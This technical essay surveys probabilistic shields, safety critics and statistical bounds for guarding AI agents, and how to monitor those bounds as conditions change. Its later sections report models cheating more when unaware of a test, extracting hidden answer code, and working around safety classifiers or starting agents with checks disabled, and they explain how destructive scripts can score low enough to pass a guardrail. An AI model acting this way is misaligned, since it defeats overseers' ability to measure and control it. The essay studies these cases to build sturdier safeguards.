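A shield blocks risky actions, using a model of the environment to work out where each action could lead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) adds one to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The shield calculates the lowest risk the agent could achieve after each action, then compares it with the risk for the safest action available. For instance, it might allow any action with up to twice the lowest risk and block the rest. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent has at least one option however dangerous the state.

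They tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of the time without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts the win rate rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the agent never won, with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was enough to dodge a ghost but not to avoid being surrounded, because by the time it could detect that danger the agent could no longer escape.

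Looking further ahead takes more computation, and errors in the model accumulate with every step. Over an unlimited time, the chance of eventual harm is often 100% for every action, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

A shield like this also doesn't track the risks already taken. It can allow a small extra risk at every step without limiting the total, which is the problem a budget is meant to solve. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that managed a device's power supply without regard for safety and reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs. Adding a step-by-step shield set for a limit of 1% did not change that figure, because the shield allowed every action.

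### Why a shield must sometimes block a safe agent

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fix this without a tradeoff. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent works on server A or server B. On either server, it can run a harmless command or one that will certainly destroy data, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would destroy data on only one server, whether A or B, meets the limit, but one that would do so on both has a risk of 100%.

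Suppose the coin picks A, and the agent chooses the destructive command. The shield can't observe what the agent would have done on B. If it blocks the command, it interferes with an agent that may have stayed within the limit. If it allows the command, it has to block the destructive command on B to enforce the limit, which interferes with an agent that would have used it only there. For any limit between 0 and 100%, there are situations like this in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some safe agent. With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because the shield can block every action that adds any risk.

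Heck and colleagues propose building up a list of permitted choices. At first the shield permits only the safest actions. When the agent tries something else, the shield blocks it. After the episode, the shield checks whether the most dangerous agent permitted by the list would still meet the limit if the blocked choice were added. If so, it adds the choice. The check has to wait until the episode is over because a shield that updated its list halfway through could permit the destructive command on A whenever the coin picked A, and on B whenever it picked B.

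This shield reduced the power-supply agent's risk from 47.9% to 1.0% and allowed 79% of its choices, slightly more than the 77% allowed by a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions. The gain was larger for a delivery drone with a 20% risk limit. The new shield allowed 54% of the drone's choices, compared with 21% under the classical shield, and the drone's risk was 16%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the conflict in another way, by making the agent divide up its risk before the coin lands. Their agent always has a risk budget, and with each action it must set a budget for every state that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, can't exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be lower than m(s), the lowest risk achievable there. For example, if an agent with a budget of 1% takes an action that leads to a quiet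 state 90% of the time and a difficult one 10% of the time, it could set budgets of 0.5% for the first and 5.5% for the second, since 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. In the coin example, it could set a budget of 100% for A or for B, but not for both.

They prove that an agent following these rules stays within its original budget, whatever else it learns to do. They also show that if the shield uses the exact values of m, the best policy under the rules earns as much as the best safe policy without them. In their largest test, an agent played a version of PAC-MAN with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The agent's limit was 1% over games of up to 1,000 steps, or 0.001% per step if divided equally. It stayed within the limit throughout training and earned significantly more than two standard methods that only learn to respect a limit.

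### Shields built from data

Both of those guarantees require the true probabilities of moving from one state to another. When the designers have only data, they can put an interval around each probability and calculate the worst-case risk within those intervals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% and a limit of 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, but may allow it later as more data narrow the interval.

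In their tests in small simulated worlds, the results depended heavily on how far the shield looked ahead. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, and follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards close to a gravity well without falling in. The shield's limit was 5% in both.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
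|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.1 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.1 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than one with a six-step lookahead. In the gravity world, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer, but with a 200-step lookahead the agent earned almost no reward.

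Caution about unfamiliar actions can also make an agent less safe. In a third environment, where the agent had to keep an aircraft away from another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the intervals for that route were narrow. Better routes had wide intervals, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar one. This shield also doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, so its 5% limit was not guaranteed to hold over a whole episode.

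Narrow intervals require a lot of data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield from a fixed set of records. They compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality and divide the error probability δ among all possible transitions. With 10,000 possible transitions and δ = 5%, narrowing an interval to within one percentage point takes about 64,000 records of the same action in the same state. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical methods may give tighter intervals. Even so, in most of their tests the shield prevented the agent from learning unsafe policies, and it helped most when data were scarce.

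Both methods require the designers to know in advance which transitions are possible. If they don't know that a command can wipe a disk, none of the intervals will cover that outcome. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise learns a set of models that contains the true one with high probability, and limits the agent to policies that are safe under every model in the set.

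### Safety critics and pessimistic values

A software agent can encounter too many states to list. A safety critic is a network that directly estimates the risk of an action, including everything that follows from it. Its training target for an action is 1 if the next state is harmful, and otherwise the critic's own estimate for the agent's next action. Over many examples, high risk estimates spread backwards from a disaster to the steps that led to it. If upgrades without a backup often end in data loss, the critic's estimate rises first for continuing such an upgrade, then for starting one, and finally for deleting the backup.

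The same mechanism spreads mistakes. If the records contain no example of an action, the critic's estimate of its risk is little more than a guess. An agent that looks for low-risk actions will pick actions whose risk was guessed too low, and the training targets then carry the error back to the estimates for earlier steps.

A conservative critic counters this by adding a term to the training loss that raises its harm estimates for actions the agent is likely to choose and lowers them for actions in the records. The estimates hardly change for actions in both groups, but they rise for actions that the agent is likely to choose and that nobody has tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that the probability of failure stays bounded throughout training with such a critic. In its experiments, however, some failures occurred even with the threshold set to zero, mainly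 because the network was still inaccurate early in training, when an agent in a new environment most needs protection.

Pessimistic value estimates apply the same idea to rewards. The agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the value it expects:

pessimistic value = expected value − k × uncertainty.

Suppose a familiar action has an expected value of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.03, and an untried one has an expected value of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Subtracting k = 2 times the uncertainty gives pessimistic values of 0.94 and 0.5, so the agent chooses the familiar action. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are realistic, and an ensemble of similar networks can all give the same wrong answer, which makes the estimated uncertainty too low. Galesloot and colleagues instead count how often each action was taken in each state in the records. If the count is at or below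 a set threshold, the new policy must choose that action in that state exactly as often as the old policy did.

Newer work combines critics with shields. *ProSh* (2025) gives the agent a risk budget like that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues but replaces the known model with a learned critic. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a critic to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of steps will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking individual steps, without reducing task performance.

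### Can a confined agent learn anything?

One objection to all these methods is that an agent restricted to familiar states will learn little and be of little use. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen. Their shield couldn't distinguish actions that the data had shown to be risky from actions that rarely appeared in the data. When it blocked both, the agent never collected the data that would have shown the harmless ones to be safe.

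Their remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and consider a random choice among all the actions, including blocked ones. In two of the five worlds, the agent found better routes this way, which it missed when it explored only the actions the shield allowed. For the software agent, the same rule would mean about one unchecked random command in every session of 25 commands, which might be acceptable on a disposable copy but not on a production server.

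Cautious expansion is slower but keeps the guarantee. SafeOpt enlarges its safe region only by experimenting inside it, and the shield of Heck and colleagues came close to its final permissiveness within 40,000 steps in most tests and never exceeded the limit. Each experiment may use up some of the risk budget, so the agent should also choose its experiments well. *Transductive Active Learning* criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, even towards settings that can't be the best, and proposes expanding only where there might be a better setting.

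In simulation, the agent can make mistakes without doing damage. Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes. They described each situation in relative terms, such as whether the player was near or far and to the north or south, so that they could reuse the results in larger mazes. This works as long as the ghosts behave the same way in the larger mazes.

Demonstrations can supply evidence about actions that the agent isn't allowed to try. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that their method can stay within the limit even while it is learning the risks, if a safe policy is available from the start to collect the data. The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's scheme has a similar role. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues don't require harmful exploration either, because a posterior can use evidence from any source, including records of other people's accidents.

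A shield can speed learning up or slow it down. In PAC-MAN, the shielded agent learned much faster than the unshielded one because it survived long enough to find out what earned points. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested a shielded agent on a task where the shortest path to the goal led through lava. It eventually earned almost the full reward, but it took significantly longer to find the safe way round than an unshielded agent took to find the direct path.

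Some useful actions remain out of reach of all these methods. A setting of 10 milliamps might be best for the patient. But if no safe path leads to it, no simulation is reliable enough, and nobody has tried it before, a doctor can find this out only by accepting a risk above the limit.

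## Checking the bounds when conditions change

A bound computed from past commands holds for future commands only if the past and future commands are exchangeable. This condition soon fails once an agent is in service, because users bring it new tasks, developers update it, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The bound itself does not show this failure, since the low score group's upper bound stays at 0.3% whatever commands arrive next.

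### New inputs and new agents

The middle score group had 15 harms in 1,500 commands. Suppose 1,350 ran on test machines and caused 9 harms (0.67%), while the other 150 ran on production servers and caused 6 (4%). If production's share of the group rises from 10% to 40%, the group's harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, although no command has become more dangerous. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the harm probability for each input stays the same.

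That probability can change too. If the backup software starts failing silently, a deletion that looks the same as last month's is riskier, and last month's outcomes are a poor predictor of its risk.

A new version of the agent can also make the guardrail's scores misleading. Suppose the old version deleted folders with a delete command, which scored high, and the new one uses a short script, which scores low. The low-scoring group then fills up with deletions, though it had none in the calibration set. An agent trained on the guardrail's past decisions may drift this way unintentionally, because training rewards it for commands that pass. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this feedback covariate shift, where the new inputs depend on the earlier data, from standard covariate shift, where they don't. The usual corrections assume the standard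 kind.

### Agents that recognise a test

Trials on copies of a system give a misleading harm rate if the agent behaves differently in tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on two of Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. But if the result holds, Fable 5.2's cheating rate without the line is almost five times what a test with the line would measure, and more trials with the line would only narrow the confidence interval around 7%.

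Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves in production. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The designers therefore can't correct test results with one standard factor.

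They also can't easily find out how large the effect is for a given model. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models.

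Test awareness matters less for the 3,000 commands in the calibration set than for trials on copies, because the commands were sampled from an agent's real work. A model that has not been deployed has no such record. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes recent production conversations, removes identifying details, and simulates how the new model would respond. Such conversations go out of date. In a related study, OpenAI had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 older public conversations, and warned that the older conversations might not reveal the same failures as current traffic.

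After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. But because the tests were built from failures, they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary commands cause harm.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the designers can keep the old outcomes and give each case a weight:

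weight = share of such cases now / share of such cases in the calibration set.

In the middle group, the weight is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for commands on test machines and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for those on production servers. The weighted harm rate is

(9 × 0.67 + 6 × 4) / (1,350 × 0.67 + 150 × 4) = 30/1,500 = 2%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced these weights into conformal prediction. Feng and colleagues use them in conformal risk control, where the rule for the cut-off becomes

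(weight of harmful actions let through + largest weight) / (total weight + largest weight) ≤ C.

The largest weight replaces the extra 1 that stood for the next action. Suppose 999 labelled actions have a total weight of 999 and the largest weight is 4. With a 1% limit, the guardrail can let through harmful actions with a total weight of at most about 6, compared with 9 under the unweighted rule. If the largest weight is 25, the guardrail must block everything. Feng and colleagues cap the weights to keep them stable, which can give too little weight to a kind of case that has become common. They don't claim that weighting fully restores the original guarantee.

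The designers also have to know the weights. Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can vary without restriction. In practice, the designers can train a classifier to tell old commands from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a command an 80% chance of being new, the command's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. This doesn't require outcomes, so the designers don't have to wait thirty days for them.

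Weighting also reduces the effective amount of evidence. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for this, the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The middle group's effective sample size is 750, half its actual size.

In the low group, a weighted estimate can be misleading. Suppose only 20 of the group's 1,000 harmless commands ran on production servers, but half of the new commands do. The weighted estimate is still zero, because none of the 1,000 commands caused harm. The effective sample size is about 78, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3.8%, which is too low. If production commands had a 14% risk and the others had none, all 20 production commands would still be harmless about 5% of the time, and the overall risk for the new commands would be 7%.

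*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also covers label shift, where harm becomes more or less common but harmful commands look the same as before. If harm doubles from 2.5% to 5% of all commands, each harmful case gets a weight of 2 and each harmless one about 0.97. These weights again raise the middle group's rate to 2%. The designers need to know the new frequency of harm to use this correction.

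### Allowing for a stated amount of change

Designers who don't know how conditions have changed can assume a limit on the size of the change and take the worst case within that limit. The result depends on how they measure the change. One measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If that distance is d, then in the worst case a share d of all cases changes from harmless to harmful.

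| Limit on the change | Worst-case harm rate | Low group, where U = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most d | U + d | 0.8% for d = 0.5 points; 1.3% for d = 1 point |
| No kind of case more than d times as common | d × U | 0.6% for d = 2; 1.5% for d = 5 |
| Relative entropy at most d | Largest q with q ln(q/U) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − U)) ≤ d | 0.6% for d = 0.001; 1.4% for d = 0.01 |

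A "case" here includes its outcome, so these bounds also allow for commands that have become more dangerous. They therefore cover more kinds of change than reweighting does, but the designers need new outcomes to measure the change, because comparing inputs alone gives only its minimum size.

It may be easier to work backwards from the risk limit to the largest change it allows. The low group's bound stays within 1% if the total variation distance is at most 0.7 percentage points, or if no kind of case has become more than 3.3 times as common. A new tool that accounts for one command in 100 adds at least one percentage point of total variation, which is too much. With a risk limit of one in a million, total variation is useless because almost any measurable change is too large.

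### Adjusting the cut-off after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), makes no assumption about how conditions change. It widens its prediction sets after each error and narrows them after each success. A guardrail that runs every command with a score of at most τ, on a scale from 0 to 1, can use the same idea:

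new τ = old τ + η × (C − harm),

where harm is 1 if the command ran and did damage, and 0 otherwise. The step size η determines how fast the cut-off moves. With C = 1% and η = 0.05, a loss lowers the cut-off by 0.0495 and any other outcome raises it by 0.0005, so 99 harmless commands cancel out one loss.

The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Once τ is negative, the guardrail blocks everything, no harm follows, and τ rises again. It can therefore never fall below −η, which limits how many losses there can have been. If τ₁ is the starting cut-off, then after any number T of commands

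losses / T ≤ C + (τ₁ + η)/(ηT).

*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a learned world model and stresses that this kind of guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. It would hold even if an adversary chose every command.

But the guarantee is about a long-run average. Starting from τ = 0.5, it allows up to 22 losses in the first 1,100 commands and about 10,000 in a million. The guardrail becomes stricter only after a loss and otherwise keeps loosening. Suppose a period without losses has raised the cut-off to its maximum of 1, and every command then starts destroying data while still scoring near zero. The guardrail will let 21 commands run before it blocks one.

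Even that assumes the guardrail receives each loss immediately. An agent that runs a million commands a year will run about 82,000 in the thirty days it takes to confirm that one command did no harm. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on the original method with bounds for shorter periods, but its method also learns from errors that have already happened. A low average error rate afterwards would not restore a customer database that the first error wiped.

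Adaptive methods suit harms that are frequent, small and quickly visible. For data loss, the designers could apply one to near misses, such as deletions that someone had to reverse using a backup.

### Looking at the record every day

Anyone running a guardrail will want to check its record regularly, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single planned check. Suppose the designers recompute a 95% interval every day, adding the same number of new commands each time. By the usual bell-curve approximation, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true rate is about 19% after 10 days and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if they keep checking indefinitely.

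A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that all contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The designers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. The posterior-to-prior rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas produces such a sequence. This guarantee requires wider intervals. In the formula of Gupta and colleagues, the width shrinks roughly like √(ln(1 + ln n)/n) instead of √(1/n). After a million commands the extra factor is only 1.6, although the formula's constants also make the intervals wide for small samples.

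These sequences assume that the harm rate is constant, so a long safe record can hide a recent change. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands without harm and its harm rate then jumps to 2%. The rate over the whole record won't reach 1% until the agent has run another 100,000 commands, 2,000 of them harmful. The designers should therefore start a new sequence every month and after every update. If they give the first sequence half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds δ.

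Designers also have to choose what triggers a response. One option is to wait for strong evidence that the harm rate has risen. For example, a monitor could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 3.33 after each harmful command and by 0.993 after each harmless one, and raise an alarm when the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a harm rate of 1% divided by its probability at 0.3%. If the true rate stays at 0.3%, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. But if the rate has risen to 1%, the alarm takes at least 590 commands on average, about six of them harmful. Under the usual rule, the agent acts only while U ≤ C, so doubt about the rate is enough to stop the commands.

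### Three losses in 400 commands

The low score group had no harms in its first 1,000 commands. Suppose 3 of its next 400 destroy data.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least 3 losses in 400 if the true rate is 0.3% | 12% |
| Chance that all 3 losses fall in the last 400 commands if nothing changed | 2.3% |
| 95% bound from all 1,400 commands, one planned look | 0.55% |
| 95% bound from the last 400, one planned look | 1.9% |
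| 95% bound from all 1,400, valid at every look | 1.2% |
| 95% bound from the last 400, valid at every look | 3.8% |

The losses are consistent with the old bound, since a group with a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least this many about one time in eight. The alarm described above would be at only 2.3. The timing of the losses is better evidence that something changed, because three losses scattered at random over 1,400 commands would all fall among the last 400 only 2.3% of the time. That evidence is weaker than the figure suggests if the designers ran the calculation because the third loss had just caught their attention.

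Whether the group still meets the 1% limit depends on which commands are relevant. If nothing has changed and this was a planned look, the bound from all 1,400 commands is 0.55% and the agent can carry on. If conditions have changed, only the last 400 are relevant, and their bound is at least 1.9%. The designers can't be confident that nothing changed, so the group no longer qualifies to run unattended.

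Pausing unnecessarily also does less harm than continuing when the rate has risen. With the earlier values of 1 for a completed command and −100 for a loss, running 400 more commands would gain about 100 if the true rate is the observed 0.75%, but lose about 360 if it is 1.9%.

The designers should send the group's commands to the fallback and investigate the three losses. If all three involved the same new backup tool, they can keep blocking commands that depend on it and consider restoring the rest. If the losses have nothing in common, they need to recalibrate the whole group. To show again that its harm rate is below 1%, they need 299 harmless commands if they check the results once, at a planned point, or about 1,000 if they monitor continuously. Those commands have to run on copies or under close supervision, since blocked commands produce no outcomes.

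They should also check how old the 400 commands are. If the commands ran evenly over the past thirty days, and losses are discovered evenly over the thirty days after a command, only about half of the losses have been found so far. The final count would then be around six, or 1.5%. The original 1,000 commands all had the full thirty days for losses to be discovered, so comparing the two counts directly makes the recent commands look safer than they are.

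### Harm that the record misses

A bound can appear to hold because losses are going unrecorded. Suppose investigators used to catch two thirds of losses but, after a change to the logs, catch only one third. If the true harm rate stays at 1.5%, the recorded rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and an adaptive guardrail would loosen its cut-off. The designers would have to keep repeating the test with planted losses to notice that investigators were catching fewer of them.

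Some labels exclude delayed harm by design. Feng and colleagues' annotators judged each phone action from the current screen and the user's goal, without seeing what happened later. This prevents the scoring model from learning from information it won't have when deployed. But if the software agent's actions were labelled this way, deleting the only backup would be marked harmless even if the database failed a week later.

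Measured rates also depend on what the evaluators count. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measured the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and a monitor that missed this would have recorded a success.

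Finally, an agent may take actions that the guardrail never checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in internal use where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones where it started other agents with the checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic attributes it to the model trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. If one command in 10,000 bypassed a guardrail, a million commands would include 100 that no bound covers.

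### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A classifier can tell new commands from the calibration set | Reweight if each kind of command is as risky as before; otherwise tighten the cut-off and recalibrate |
| Commands of a kind the calibration set hardly contains | Fall back for those commands and label a sample run on copies |
| A new agent, or one trained on the guardrail's decisions | Fall back until there are enough labelled commands from that agent to recalibrate |
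| The guardrail approves a growing share of commands | Relabel a random sample of approved commands; tighten if they are riskier than their scores suggest |
| Recorded harm falls after a change to logs or backups | Plant losses to measure the detection rate, then relabel |
| Harm rates differ between tests and service | Recalibrate on service records |
| The monitoring bound exceeds the risk limit | Fall back, investigate, then recalibrate |
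| A single irreversible loss | Fall back at once for that kind of command, whatever the bound |

The designers should usually restrict the agent first and recalibrate afterwards, because tightening the cut-off and falling back take effect immediately, while new labels take thirty days. Tightening works only if the score still ranks commands correctly. If a new agent's destructive scripts score near zero, a stricter cut-off blocks harmless commands but still lets the scripts through.
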